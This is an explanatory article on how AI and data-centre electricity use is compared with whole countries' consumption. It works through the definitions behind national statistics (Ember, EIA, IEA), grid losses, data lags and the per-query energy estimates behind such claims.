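# Comparing AI's electricity use and carbon emissions with those of whole countries

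## What it means to say that AI uses as much electricity as a country

Researchers, companies, journalists and UN bodies often convey how much electricity artificial intelligence (AI) uses by comparing it with a country. They take an estimate of what an AI service, the chips that run AI, or the buildings that house those chips consume in a year, and name a country that consumes about the same amount. The comparison is easy to picture but harder to check, because different people worked out the two numbers by different methods.

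A widely reported example from June 2026 is *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), a United Nations University report. It put the electricity use of the world's data centres, the buildings that hold the servers behind AI and other online services, at 448 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2025. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours, the unit used on household electricity bills. According to the report, if data centres were a country, they would have ranked 11th in the world for electricity use, behind France (468 TWh) and ahead of Saudi Arabia (422 TWh).

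### A ratio of two estimates

Any such comparison is a ratio of the AI total to a country's total. Dividing the AI total of 448 by France's 468 gives 0.96, and dividing it by Saudi Arabia's 422 gives 1.06. A rank summarizes these ratios across countries. The AI total ranks eleventh because the ratio is below one for ten countries and above one for the rest.

The 448 TWh figure for data centres is an estimate, not a metered total. Aczel and colleagues took it from Gartner (2025), a business research firm, which published it on 17 November 2025, six weeks before the end of the year it covers. The national figures come from Ember, an energy think tank that collects electricity statistics from around the world, and they also change between editions. A newer edition, with 2025 figures for most of the large consumers, puts France at 477 TWh and Saudi Arabia at 455 TWh (a 2024 figure). Data centres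 rank twelfth against that edition because Ember's figure for Saudi Arabia rose by 8%, while the data-centre estimate stayed the same.

What the AI total counts matters a good deal more, because data centres also run email, video streaming, maps and online banking. Aczel and colleagues attribute about 93 of the 448 TWh to AI, roughly a fifth, which would rank 39th among countries, a little above Finland and Belgium. Headline writers often drop the distinction. El Mostrador's *ONU* (2026), a Deutsche Welle story on a Chilean news site, has a headline that translates as "only ten countries use more electricity than AI", but that rank is for all data centres, which use almost five times as much as the report attributes to AI. The UN's own publicity had already confused the two. The subtitle of the press release, UNRIC's *UN Scientists* (2026), gives AI's power use by 2030 as triple that of 650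 million people, but the comparison is based on a projection of 945 TWh for all data centres. Borenstein (2026), in *UN calculates nation-sized environmental footprints for AI and data centers*, an Associated Press story, made the same claim about data centres.

Analysts also disagree far more about AI's electricity use than about the total for all data centres. The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body, estimates that all data centres used 485 TWh in 2025, according to Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026). That is 8% above Gartner's estimate. For AI-focused data centres, the IEA's estimate of 155 TWh is two-thirds above Gartner's 93 TWh, partly because the two organisations define "AI" differently. Using the IEA's figure moves AI from 39th to 31st in Ember's newer data.

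Whether a comparison holds can depend on which figure is used for the country's consumption. *America's biggest data centers use as much power as entire countries* (Edwards 2026, in *Newsweek*) reports a Harvard-led estimate that 403 hyperscale data centres in the United States (the largest class of site) used about 82 TWh between May 2024 and April 2025. Edwards wrote that this was more than Denmark, Finland, Nigeria or Venezuela consumed in 2024, based on figures from the statistics website Worldometer. Ember puts Finland at 83 TWh in the edition that the UN University team used and at 88 TWh for 2025, so Finland drops off the list with Ember's numbers. Denmark and Nigeria, at around 40 TWh each, are still well below the data centres' total, and Venezuela, at 80 TWh, is just below it.

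### Power and energy

According to Edwards's headline, data centres use as much "power" as countries, but the figures below it are amounts of energy. IEEE, the engineers' professional association, describes confusing kilowatts, which measure power, with kilowatt-hours, which measure energy, as the most persistent mistake people make about the kilowatt-hour.

Power is the rate at which something uses electricity at a given moment, and its unit is the watt. Energy is the amount it uses over a stretch of time, in watt-hours. The example in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How is Electricity Measured?* (2008) is a 15-watt light bulb, which uses 15 watt-hours in an hour. The larger units work the same way. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts and a gigawatt (GW) is a billion, as explained in the EIA's *Measuring electricity*, a page from the US Energy Information Administration, the American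 government's energy statistics office. Companies usually describe data centres in MW or GW, whereas national figures come in TWh per year, so anyone comparing the two has to convert. A year has 8,760 hours, and one gigawatt for 8,760 hours is 8,760 gigawatt-hours, or 8.76 TWh:

**TWh per year = GW × 8.76**

The GW in this formula has to be the average over the whole year, but published GW figures often aren't annual averages. Gartner (2026), for example, puts the power demand of the world's data centres in 2025 at 104 GW and their consumption at 447 TWh. Drawing 104 GW all year would use 911 TWh, whereas 447 TWh corresponds to an average of 51 GW, about 49% of 104 GW. The 104 GW figure is therefore presumably a peak or a capacity, the power that has to be available rather than the average power used. Multiplying it by 8.76 would double the total and move data centres from twelfth place in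 Ember's data to sixth, between Japan and Brazil.

### Training and inference

A total for AI's electricity use usually covers both training and inference. In training, a developer feeds huge amounts of text, images or other data through a model and adjusts its internal numbers until it performs well, which can take months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. It continues for as long as people use the model and grows with the number of users.

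Even a large training run uses little electricity on a national scale. Aczel and colleagues cite an estimate that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, used 50 to 70 gigawatt-hours (0.05 to 0.07 TWh) over 100 days, an average of 21 to 29 MW. They put inference at 80 to 90% of AI's energy use. Our World in Data also thinks inference probably dominates, and cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training xAI's large model Grok 4 took about 0.31 TWh, or 0.2% of the IEA's AI total for 2025. One model's training is only weak evidence that inference dominates, because developers train many models and run many experiments along the way. They rarely publish the electricity use of any of this work, so the 80 to 90% is itself an estimate. A comparison based on training one model will match a far smaller country than one based on all of AI's electricity use in a year.

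### From hardware to a yearly total

An analyst who knows what hardware a data centre contains but has no access to its electricity bills can estimate its electricity use from the rated power of each chip or server, which is the power its maker designed it to draw at full load. Hardware rarely draws that much around the clock, so the analyst multiplies the rated power by a utilisation rate, the average share of that power the hardware draws.

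Data centres also use electricity for things other than computing, mostly cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is a data centre's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computing equipment uses. At a PUE of 1.2, the rest of the building uses 0.2 kilowatt-hours for every kilowatt-hour the computing equipment uses. In a 2023 Scientific American interview, *The AI Boom Could Use a Shocking Amount of Electricity*, the data scientist Alex de Vries estimated that cooling adds around 10% to electricity use at Google and 50% at the average data centre worldwide. If cooling were the only overhead, those figures would correspond to PUEs of 1.1 and 1.5.

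Putting the pieces together:

**TWh per year = rated power in GW × utilisation rate × PUE × 8.76**

A hypothetical data centre has computing equipment with a rated power of 100 MW. This size is realistic, since the IEA gives 10 to 25 MW for a traditional data centre and more than 100 MW for the big AI sites. At a utilisation rate of 80%, the equipment draws 80 MW on average, and a PUE of 1.2 brings the whole building to 96 MW. Over the 8,760 hours in a year, the building uses about 0.84 TWh. In Ember's data for 2024, Belize and the Maldives each used 0.85 TWh, so it would be fair to write that this one building uses as much electricity as Belize.

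Other assumptions about the same equipment would lead to a comparison with a different country. At 50% utilisation and Google's PUE of 1.1, it would use 0.48 TWh a year, about as much as the Faroe Islands. At full load all year, in a building with a PUE of 1.5, it would use 1.31 TWh, which is 2.7 times as much and more than Barbados uses.

Comparisons with households rely on the same unstated assumptions. The IEA says a 100 MW site uses as much electricity in a year as 100,000 households. This is true if the site draws its full 100 MW all year and each household uses 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year.

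### A ladder of national figures

The national figures below help in judging claims of this kind. They are Ember's for 2025, except the one for Barbados, where the latest is from 2024. The last column converts each total into the constant power that would produce it, for comparison with a data centre's average power draw.

| Place | Yearly consumption (TWh) | Equivalent constant power (GW) |
|---|---|---|
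| Barbados | 1.1 | 0.13 |
| Luxembourg | 6.7 | 0.76 |
| Ireland | 38 | 4.3 |
| Finland | 88 | 10 |
| United Kingdom | 321 | 37 |
| Germany | 520 | 59 |
| Japan | 1,030 | 118 |
| United States | 4,536 | 518 |
| World | 31,747 | 3,624 |

By this measure the 448 TWh for all data centres is 1.4% of the world's electricity and the 93 TWh for AI is 0.3%.

Countries are unevenly spaced when ranked by electricity use. Eight of them (Venezuela, Belgium, Finland, Chile, Uzbekistan, Colombia, Kuwait and Algeria) use between 80 and 94 TWh a year, so a 15% error in an AI total of that size can shift its rank by eight places. No country falls between Germany at 520 TWh and South Korea at 625 TWh, so an estimate in that range could be wrong by a fifth without changing AI's rank.

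Figures based on different country rankings are also hard to combine. The IEA expects data centres to use around 950 TWh in 2030, which it describes as slightly more than Japan consumes today. Aczel and colleagues, with nearly the same projection (945 TWh), rank data centres sixth in the world, which in Ember's data is just below Japan. Part of the reason is probably that Ember includes grid losses in its national totals, while other definitions of consumption exclude them.

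### The Bitcoin precedent

Analysts ranked Bitcoin's electricity use against that of countries before they did the same with AI. Bitcoin is a digital currency whose "miners" run specialised computers around the clock, competing to add the next batch of transactions to a shared ledger and earn new coins. As with AI, no one meters the whole network, so analysts have to estimate its electricity use from what is known about the machines and the finances of mining.

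Alex de Vries (later de Vries-Gao) created the best-known tracker, the Bitcoin Energy Consumption Index. Scientific American's *Data Centers Will Use Twice as Much Energy by 2030* identifies him as the founder of Digiconomist, the website that publishes the index. In 2023 he wrote the first widely cited comparison of AI's electricity use with a country's, choosing Ireland. The UN University institute also moved from Bitcoin to AI. Sanaz Chamanara and Kaveh Madani, who co-wrote its 2026 report, had written its 2023 report on the climate, water and land footprints of Bitcoin.

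Cryptocurrency also affects the AI comparisons because some published totals for data centres include mining and others leave it out. Our World in Data estimates that mining uses 150 to 200 TWh a year, which falls between Iraq and Malaysia in Ember's ranking of countries. That is at least as much as most estimates of AI's use in 2025.

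## How national electricity figures are compiled

Ember puts Iraq's electricity use at 157 TWh in 2024. EIA puts it at 66 TWh in 2022, a figure that the website GlobalPetrolPrices reproduces in *Electricity Consumption by Country*. The figures differ so much because the two organisations measure electricity at different points between the power station and the customer, and Iraq's grid loses about half of the electricity that enters it.

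Most countries lose far less, and the choice of source usually shifts a national figure by 5 to 15%, which is still enough to change the order of a ranking.

### From the power station to the table

A national figure starts with meters at power stations. The IEA's *Electricity information* (2026), the documentation for the agency's electricity database, defines gross production as the output at the terminals of the main generators. Power stations use some of this for cooling, fuel handling and lighting, and the remainder is net production. Meters on cross-border lines record imports and exports. Transformers and cables lose part of the electricity as heat, and utilities meter what reaches homes, factories and offices. Utilities report their readings to a ministry, regulator or statistics office, and governments send the yearly totals to international bodies on standard questionnaires.

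Some countries generate far more or far less electricity than they use. In EIA's figures for 2021, Paraguay generated 40 TWh and consumed 8, because it exports most of its hydropower, while Luxembourg generated 0.9 TWh and consumed 6. Mistaking generation for consumption would misstate either country's electricity use by a factor of five or more.

Nobody meters grid losses, so the EIA calculates the US figure by adding imports to net generation, then subtracting exports and what customers used. It labels the remainder "Losses and Unaccounted for". Any figure calculated this way also includes theft, faulty meters and bookkeeping errors. Where many people connect to the grid without paying, much of the recorded loss is electricity that people used.

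Ember's *Data Methodology* says that small diesel generators and rooftop solar panels very rarely have meters, so countries estimate their output or leave it out. Electricity that factories generate in their own power stations can also go unreported. Indonesia's industry has been burning much more coal without a matching rise in reported generation, and Ember suspects that nickel plants there produce a lot of electricity that appears in no statistics.

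EIA's world electricity totals for 2021 are 779 TWh of imports and 760 TWh of exports, although the two should be equal because every exported kilowatt-hour is another country's import. The 19 TWh difference is as much as Iceland uses in a year.

### Net consumption and electricity demand

EIA publishes net consumption, which counts electricity roughly where the customer receives it:

**Net consumption = net generation + imports − exports − grid losses**

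Ember publishes electricity demand, which leaves the losses in:

**Electricity demand = generation + imports − exports**

The IEA reports a version of each under other names. Its "energy supplied" is net production plus imports minus exports, less the electricity used to pump water uphill at hydro plants and to make heat for sale. Subtracting grid losses gives "total consumption (calculated)", which is close to EIA's net consumption. The IEA also reports "total consumption (observed)", the amount recorded in surveys of users, and lists the gap between the two as a statistical difference.

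The United Nations energy yearbook gives two measures for every country: supply, which is production plus imports minus exports, and final consumption, which excludes losses and the energy industry's own use. Final consumption is therefore narrower than the IEA's total consumption, which includes the electricity that coal mines, refineries and gas plants use. None of these tables has a row for AI. The IEA counts the industry that runs data centres under "commercial and public services", together with shops, schools and hospitals.

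| | EIA net consumption | IEA total consumption | Ember electricity demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations' own use | taken out | taken out | left in, where the source gives gross generation |
| Grid losses | taken out | taken out | left in |
| Electricity for pumped hydro | no separate line in the formula | taken out | left in |

Ember aims to use gross generation, and when it converts between gross and net it adjusts by 6% for power stations that burn fuel and 1% for others. A country that runs mainly on coal therefore looks about 5% bigger on Ember's measure than on a net one, before counting grid losses. Ember also describes the data it takes from EIA as gross, which seems inconsistent with EIA's use of net generation. If that description is a mistake, countries with EIA figures look a few per cent too small compared with those with figures from Eurostat, the EU's statistics office.

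### One country, one year, two figures

The table below applies both formulas to EIA's own inputs for 2021, so that only the definition changes.

| Country | Electricity demand (TWh) | Grid losses (TWh) | Net consumption (TWh) | Share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 4,204 | 225 | 3,979 | 5% |
| India | 1,700 | 257 | 1,443 | 15% |
| France | 485 | 38 | 447 | 8% |
| United Kingdom | 314 | 27 | 287 | 9% |
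| Iraq | 116 | 63 | 53 | 54% |

EIA's *India aims to reduce high electricity transmission and distribution system losses* (2015) put India's losses at almost 20% of generation, more than twice the world average. They had fallen to 16.64%, or about 290 TWh, in the fiscal year that ended in March 2024, according to The Sunday Guardian, an Indian newspaper. That is three times the electricity Gartner attributes to AI worldwide.

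EIA's 2023 figures for Ireland, as OpenFactbook reproduces them, show consumption of 32.3 TWh, which excludes 2.5 TWh of losses. Adding the losses gives 34.8 TWh, close to the 35 TWh that Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, reports as gross electricity supply, which includes them.

Gartner's figure of 93 TWh for AI in 2025 falls between Iraq's two figures in the table, and also between the more recent figures of 66 TWh from EIA and 157 TWh from Ember. AI therefore uses more electricity than Iraq according to EIA's data, but less according to Ember's. The comparison between France and all data centres, at 448 TWh, also depends on the source. Data centres rank just behind France in Ember's data, but level with or ahead of it in EIA's, which put France's consumption at 447 TWh in 2021 and 432 TWh in 2022.

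The definitions also explain the disagreement over whether data centres will overtake Japan in 2030. Japan has no power cables to its neighbours, so Ember's figure of 1,030 TWh is the country's gross generation. Subtracting power stations' own use would lower it by about 4.5%, assuming that three-quarters of Japan's electricity comes from plants that run on fuel. Subtracting grid losses would lower it by another 4.4%, their share in the EIA's 2021 figures. That leaves around 940 TWh, just under the IEA's projection of about 950 TWh for data centres.

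Net consumption is the better match for an AI total, because an estimate that scales up from servers to the whole building leaves out the electricity lost in the grid on the way there. Ember's national figures include those losses for every customer in the country, so an analyst would have to add them to the data centre total before comparing the two. EIA's data imply a world average loss of about 7%, which would raise the data centre total from 448 TWh to 483 TWh, above France's 477 TWh for 2025. But 7% is probably too high for very large sites, which often connect to high-voltage lines where losses are small. At 2%, the total would be 457 TWh, below France's.

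Iraq is an exception to this advice. If a large part of its recorded loss is unpaid use, net consumption understates what Iraqis use, and actual use lies between that figure and the total including losses.

### Late, revised and projected figures

A country's figure for a given year takes a long time to become final. *Electricity Production, Consumption & Trade* (2025), the data company Alphacast's copy of the EIA's international data, was updated on 26 September 2025 but ends in 2023. The IEA's April 2026 edition has figures up to 2024 for the 38 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and for 14 other countries. Its worldwide tables, last updated in July 2025, stop at 2023 except for some provisional 2024 totals, a few of which the IEA estimated itself.

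Ember publishes much faster, but relies on estimates to do so. It updates its *Yearly Electricity Data* download page twice a month. When a country has not yet published data for a full year, Ember takes its last annual figure and adds the change in each fuel shown in monthly data. If some months are also missing, Ember estimates them with statistical models that use seasonal patterns and forecasts of economic growth. It aims for these projections to match "roughly what would be expected by eye". If a country has a generation figure but no trade figure, Ember uses the previous year's trade figure. Ember's latest figure for Ukraine is from 2022.

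The lag matters because electricity use is growing quickly. Ember's world total rose 7%, from 29,665 TWh in 2023 to 31,747 TWh in 2025, and its total for China rose 12%. Dividing a 2025 AI total by a 2022 national figure therefore makes AI look larger relative to the country than it is. EIA's figure for Ireland rose from 29.7 TWh in 2022 to 32.3 TWh in 2023, so an AI service using 31 TWh would use more electricity than Ireland by the 2022 figure but less by the 2023 figure.

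A single year can also be unusual. *Newsweek*'s comparison of American data centres with Finland holds on EIA's 2022 figure for Finland, which is 80.6 TWh against about 82 TWh for the data centres, but fails on Ember's 2025 figure of 88 TWh. Grid losses explain only about 3 TWh of the difference between the two Finnish figures. Finland had consumed 84 TWh in 2021, and electricity was exceptionally expensive across Europe in 2022.

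National figures also don't all cover the same 12 months. EIA (2025) puts India's generation at 1,802 TWh in 2023, while The Sunday Guardian gives 1,744 TWh for the fiscal year that began that April. India's generation was growing, so the later period should have the higher figure. The fiscal-year figure is probably lower because official totals often leave out factories' own power stations. Ember notes that India's monthly coal figures likewise cover only electricity fed into the grid.

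### Small states and territories

National figures are least reliable for the countries that use the least electricity, which are also the ones that single AI models or services tend to be compared with. EIA's data for 2021 show Bhutan generating 9 TWh, exporting 5 TWh and consuming 3 TWh. EIA's consumption figure for 2022 is 11.5 TWh, and Ember's for 2024 is 12.5 TWh, or 15.7 MWh per person, more than in the United States. Bhutan sells much of its hydropower to India, so its exports are probably missing from the later figures. Ember sets net imports to zero for countries where it has no trade figures. A claim that an AI service uses as much electricity as Bhutan could therefore mean 3 TWh or 12 TWh.

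Many of the places in these tables are not countries. Ember's documentation refers to 215 places, while the United Nations has 193 member states. Gibraltar, Greenland, Guam and the Falkland Islands have their own entries. The sovereign states of Andorra, Liechtenstein, Monaco, San Marino and Palau have no section in Ember's country notes.

Whether a list of countries includes places that are not UN members makes no difference to a comparison with France, but it makes a large difference to claims that AI uses more electricity than some number of countries. An online broker has used EIA's data to make such counts for a chatbot. Ember's ranking has fifty entries below 1 TWh a year. Eighteen of them are not UN members, and most of those are territories of Britain, France, the United States or Denmark. The list also includes Western Sahara, a disputed territory, with a figure from 2009. A service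 that used 1 TWh a year would therefore use more electricity than fifty countries if every entry is counted, but more than 32 if only UN members are.

Agreement between EIA and Ember on a small place is not independent confirmation. Ember takes its figures for Gibraltar, Greenland and Kenya from EIA, and uses EIA for most places not covered by Eurostat or the Energy Institute, a professional body that publishes a yearly statistical review. For India, it combines the Energy Institute's figures for generation with EIA's figures for net imports.

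### Wikipedia and other copies

People who write about AI's electricity use rarely open these databases and usually get a country's figure from a secondhand source. Wikipedia's *List of countries by electricity consumption* uses Ember's data and labels the column "consumption", but the figures are for electricity demand, which includes grid losses. A March 2026 copy of the list still had Ember's numbers for 2023. GlobalPetrolPrices also has a consumption column, but it uses EIA's net consumption for 2022. Although the two lists look alike, their figures for India differ by hundreds of terawatt-hours.

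Our World in Data's *Electricity demand* (2026) labels the measure correctly. It republishes Ember's series after some further processing. The January 2026 update ends in 2024 and the next is due in January 2027, so for most of 2026 its figures have been a year behind those on Ember's own site.

The *World Factbook*, published by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), was for many years the other obvious source of national electricity figures. Its definition of electricity consumption, which survives in IndexMundi's *Electricity* (2020), starts with generation plus imports minus exports, which is demand, and then attributes any discrepancy to grid losses. The Factbook's figure for Ireland, 32.3 TWh, is the one after losses, so its consumption figures exclude them. The CIA closed the Factbook in February 2026 without giving a reason, according to the Associated Press' *CIA ends publication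 of its popular World Factbook reference tool* (2026). Copies such as OpenFactbook remain online, with electricity figures for 2023 that the CIA will no longer update.

When a comparison cites only "Wikipedia" or "the Factbook", readers can often identify the original source from the number. For the United Kingdom, about 289 TWh points to EIA and about 321 TWh to Ember.

### EIA's international data in 2025 and 2026

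EIA lost more than 100 people, about 30% of its staff, in the months after President Trump's second term began, according to Argus Media's *EIA delays some reports after staffing cuts* (2025). Reports on uranium, solar panels and biofuels came out late. The most important disruption for international work was to the International Energy Outlook, EIA's projection of world energy use. ProPublica's *The Latest Trump and DOGE Casualty* reported that EIA had privately told its staff it was scrapping the 2025 edition. In late August a spokesperson was less definite, saying it might not appear until January, according to Reuters' *US energy data agency, after staff cuts, delays reports on uranium* (2025). The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025), a review of the health of American official statistics, described the edition as probably cancelled because of staff losses.

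The Outlook is a forecast, however. Comparisons with countries use EIA's historical tables, a separate product that EIA was still updating in September 2025. At that point the tables ended in 2023, but a delay of that length was normal before the cuts. In January 2024, the full country table went only as far as 2021. The Factbook's final entries, from early 2026, also stop at 2023.

The staff cuts had no visible effect on EIA's historical tables up to the autumn of 2025. The risk is to the follow-up work that small countries' data need, such as tracking down a missing trade figure or noticing that Bhutan's consumption has almost quadrupled. EIA has fewer people for this work while it is also trying to measure the electricity use of American data centres. Any decline in the quality of EIA's data would spread to other sources, because Ember relies on EIA for many small places and other sites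 copy Ember.

### The average American household

EIA also publishes the household figure that journalists use when a country seems too large or too remote for comparison. According to EIA's *Energy use in homes*, the average American household uses about 10,500 kilowatt-hours a year. The figure comes from the Residential Energy Consumption Survey, which collects data on a sample of homes, including their electricity use. Like net consumption, it includes only the electricity that reaches the customer, not losses in generation and delivery.

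A second EIA figure is easy to confuse with it. EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024) gives 10,791 kilowatt-hours for 2022, the amount utilities sold per residential customer. Sales exclude the electricity a home gets from its own solar panels. In Louisiana, where few homes have panels, the 2020 figures are close, at 14,779 kilowatt-hours in the survey and 14,407 in the sales data. In Hawaii, where many homes have them, the survey gives 7,976 kilowatt-hours and the sales data 6,446, so sales leave out about a fifth of household use there.

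The household figure changes earlier comparisons only slightly. The IEA says a 100 MW data centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. Running at full power all year, it would use as much as about 83,000 American households.

Comparisons with households and with countries measure different things, because a household's 10,500 kilowatt-hours cover only what people use at home, while a country's total also covers its factories, offices, shops, railways and data centres. EIA's *Global electricity consumption continues to rise faster than population* (2020) reports that American consumption was nearly 12,000 kilowatt-hours per person in 2017, more than an average household uses at home. Dividing EIA's American total for 2022, 4,128 TWh, by the household average gives 393 million households, about three times as many as the United States has.

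The same AI total can look large or small depending on what it is compared with. Gartner's figure of 93 TWh equals the electricity used at home by 8.9 million American households, about 7% of all US households, but only a little over 2% of the country's electricity.

Differences in industry also distort comparisons between countries. Iceland uses about 19 TWh a year, or roughly 50,000 kilowatt-hours per person, mainly because of its large aluminium smelters. In Ember's data, Nigeria uses about twice as much electricity in total, for a population several hundred times larger.

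## Estimates built from energy per query

A comparison with a country also needs a figure for AI. For a single service such as ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, writers usually multiply the number of questions people ask by an estimate of the electricity that each answer takes:

**Yearly energy = queries per year × watt-hours per query**

A trillion queries at one watt-hour (Wh) each use one terawatt-hour. The inputs are harder to check than the arithmetic. OpenAI occasionally announces how many people use ChatGPT and how many prompts they send, but it doesn't publish measurements of its electricity use, and estimates of the energy used per answer range from 0.25 Wh to about 40 Wh.

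### The BestBrokers series

BestBrokers, a website that compares online brokers, has published this calculation for ChatGPT at least four times since 2024, and news sites from Africa to South-East Asia have reprinted it. BestBrokers has no access to OpenAI's data centres, so its totals are not authoritative figures for ChatGPT's electricity use. But because the formula stayed the same while the inputs changed, the totals show how the method responds to different inputs.

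The 2024 version, which IT Edge News reprinted, assumed that 100 million weekly users each asked 15 questions a week. Hoffman (2025), in *AI’s Power Demand*, replaced that assumption with OpenAI's count of a billion queries a day. ScandAsia's *ChatGPT uses energy similar to half of Denmark’s annual electricity consumption* covers the December 2025 version, and Electronics Media's *AI’s Power Demand* covers the March 2026 version.

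| Version | Weekly users | Queries a year | Wh per query | Total (TWh) | Places named |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 100 million | 78 billion | 2.9 | 0.227 | Above each of 12 small countries and territories, including Gibraltar, Grenada and Samoa |
| Early 2025 | 300 million | 365 billion | 2.9 | 1.059 | Above each of 40 countries and territories, including Barbados, Fiji and Haiti |
| December 2025 | 810 million | 912 billion | 18.9 | 17.2 | Comparable to Slovenia, Puerto Rico and Iceland |
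| March 2026 | 900 million | 1.17 trillion | 18.9 | 22.15 | Above Puerto Rico (18.7 TWh) and Slovenia (14.3 TWh) |

From the first version to the last, the total rose about 98-fold, because queries rose 15-fold and energy per query rose 6.5-fold.

Growth in ChatGPT's audience accounts for a ninefold increase in queries. The remaining factor of 1.7 comes from BestBrokers raising its assumption from 15 prompts a week per user to 25. The higher number has better support. *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand* (Garland and Heneghan, 2026) cites usage data that imply about 26 messages a week per active ChatGPT user in 2025. OpenAI's figure of a billion queries a day from 300 million users comes to 23 a week each. The 2024 version therefore probably undercounted queries, and 1.17 trillion a year is plausible for March 2026.

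The energy per query is much less reliable. Between early 2025 and December 2025, BestBrokers' total rose 16-fold while queries rose only 2.5-fold. The rest of the increase came from replacing 2.9 Wh per query with 18.9 Wh, a figure from a different research group that used a different method. At 2.9 Wh, the December total would have been 2.6 TWh. BestBrokers said increasingly sophisticated AI systems were driving a sharp rise in electricity demand. Newer models may well use more electricity per answer, but the switch to a different source isn't evidence that they do.

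BestBrokers also changed its source for national electricity figures, from EIA in early 2025 to Ember, whose figures include grid losses, in March 2026. Its count of 40 places below 1.06 TWh came from EIA's data. Ember lists more places below that level, so the switch alone would have raised the count.

### The origin of 2.9 watt-hours

The figure of 2.9 Wh per request comes from the 2023 article in which Alex de Vries compared AI's electricity use with Ireland's. He started with an estimate of the server hardware ChatGPT needed in early 2023, made by SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip industry. At full power, those servers would use 564 megawatt-hours a day. Dividing by 195 million requests a day gives 2.9 Wh.

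In 2025, Epoch AI traced the assumptions behind the result. SemiAnalysis had assumed 4,000 tokens of input and 2,000 of output for every request. A token is the unit of text a model processes, about three-quarters of a word, so each answer would have been 1,500 words long. In a large collection of real chatbot conversations, the average answer was under 270 tokens, or about 200 words. De Vries also assumed that the servers drew their full rated power around the clock and used Nvidia's A100 chips, a generation that OpenAI has since largely replaced. These assumptions raise the estimate. However, according to *TokWatt* (Bahi, 2026), a database of 134 published estimates of the energy AI uses per task, de Vries left out cooling, which would add about 13%.

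The estimate, rounded to 3 Wh, is the source of the popular claim that a ChatGPT question uses ten times as much electricity as a Google search. Google published the 0.3 Wh figure for a search in 2009, so the claim compares AI on 2023 hardware with a search engine from 14 years earlier.

### The origin of 18.9 watt-hours

BestBrokers credits the 18.9 Wh to the University of Rhode Island's AI lab. The lab's method appears in Jegham, Abdelatti and colleagues (2025), in *How Hungry is AI?*, which covers 30 models. The researchers couldn't meter commercial models, so they worked from how long each model takes to answer:

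**Wh per query = response time in hours × watts attributed to the query × PUE**

The response time is the wait before the first token plus the time the model takes to write the rest. Both figures come from public speed tests.

The power estimate is largely guesswork. The group assumed that OpenAI's large models run on Nvidia servers with a rated power of 10.2 kilowatts and eight H100 or H200 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. It assumed that the GPUs draw 45 to 60% of their rated power and the rest of the server draws 50%. It also assumed that each server handles eight queries at once, so it assigned an eighth of the power to each. With Microsoft's PUE of 1.12, each query uses roughly 730 watts while it is being answered. The estimate for GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model in early 2025, is 0.42 Wh for a 300-token answer, which corresponds to about two seconds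 at that power.

GPT-5 came out in August 2025, after that version of the study. Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT 5 power consumption could be as much as eight times higher* reports the lab's estimate that a 1,000-token GPT-5 answer uses 18.35 Wh on average and up to 40 Wh. BestBrokers gives a slightly higher figure, 18.9 Wh, without explaining the difference. If the lab also attributed 730 watts to each GPT-5 query, an answer using 18.35 Wh would take about 90 seconds.

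The estimate is therefore mostly measured waiting time multiplied by an assumed power draw, and it depends heavily on the assumptions. For GPT-4o, Jegham and colleagues found that processing sixteen queries at once instead of eight cuts the energy per query by 43%, while processing four nearly doubles it. Delays unrelated to computing, such as time spent in a queue, also count as energy use. Tom's Hardware points out that the estimate would be wrong if OpenAI runs GPT-5 on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which are up to four times faster.

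In a slide presentation, Jegham and colleagues check their estimate of 0.42 Wh for GPT-4o against the 0.34 Wh that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, gave for ChatGPT. The two figures are close, which supports the method reasonably well for short answers from GPT-4o. Jegham and colleagues present no such check for GPT-5.

BestBrokers then applied the GPT-5 figure to every ChatGPT prompt. As the Electronics Media article itself explains, GPT-5 answers easy questions quickly and sends hard ones to a slower reasoning mode, which works through intermediate steps before replying. The lab's estimate for a short GPT-5 answer with minimal reasoning, which Bahi includes in his database, is below 1 Wh. The 18 or 19 Wh figure is for a long answer with substantial reasoning, which few of the 3.2 billion daily prompts are likely to need.

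The lab's own yearly total for ChatGPT in 2025 was 0.39 to 0.46 TWh, which Jegham and colleagues compared with the use of 35,000 American homes. They projected 772 billion GPT-4o queries, 80% short and 20% medium-length. BestBrokers' total for December 2025 is about 40 times as high, with only 18% more queries. The two totals don't strictly contradict each other, because the lab made its projection before GPT-5 came out, but the gap shows how much such estimates depend on the choice of model and length of answer.

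### Lower figures from Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google

Epoch AI estimated the energy of a GPT-4o query from the amount of computing it requires:

1. Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations for each of the model's active parameters, the internal numbers it uses for that token. Epoch AI assumed 100 billion of these and an answer of 500 tokens, which makes 100 trillion operations.
2. An H100 chip can perform 989 trillion operations a second, so at top speed the answer would take a tenth of a second. Chips answering queries reach perhaps 10% of top speed, which makes it one second.
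3. Each chip accounts for up to 1,500 watts once the rest of the server and the building are included. At a utilisation rate of 70%, that is 1,050 watts for one second, or 0.3 Wh.

Epoch AI chose most of these inputs to err on the high side and acknowledged that other reasonable choices would give estimates from 0.1 to 4 Wh. OpenAI doesn't disclose GPT-4o's size, and the 10% figure is inferred from the prices companies charge for running openly available models.

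Altman wrote in a June 2025 blog post, quoted in Willison (2025), that "the average query uses about 0.34 watt-hours". He didn't say how OpenAI measured this, whether the figure includes cooling or idle servers, which models it covers, or whether "average" means the mean.

Google is the only one of the three to publish a measurement along with its method. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) metered the machines that run the Gemini app and divided their energy by the number of prompts. The median text prompt in May 2025 used 0.24 Wh. Google's AI chips accounted for 0.14 Wh, the processors and memory of their host computers for 0.06 Wh, machines kept idle as a reserve for 0.02 Wh, and cooling and other overheads for 0.02 Wh. The figure excludes training, data storage, the user's own device and the network outside Google's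 control.

The same study shows how much an estimate of energy per query depends on what it includes. The median fell to 0.10 Wh when the researchers counted only the AI chips, and only in the most efficient tenth of data centres.

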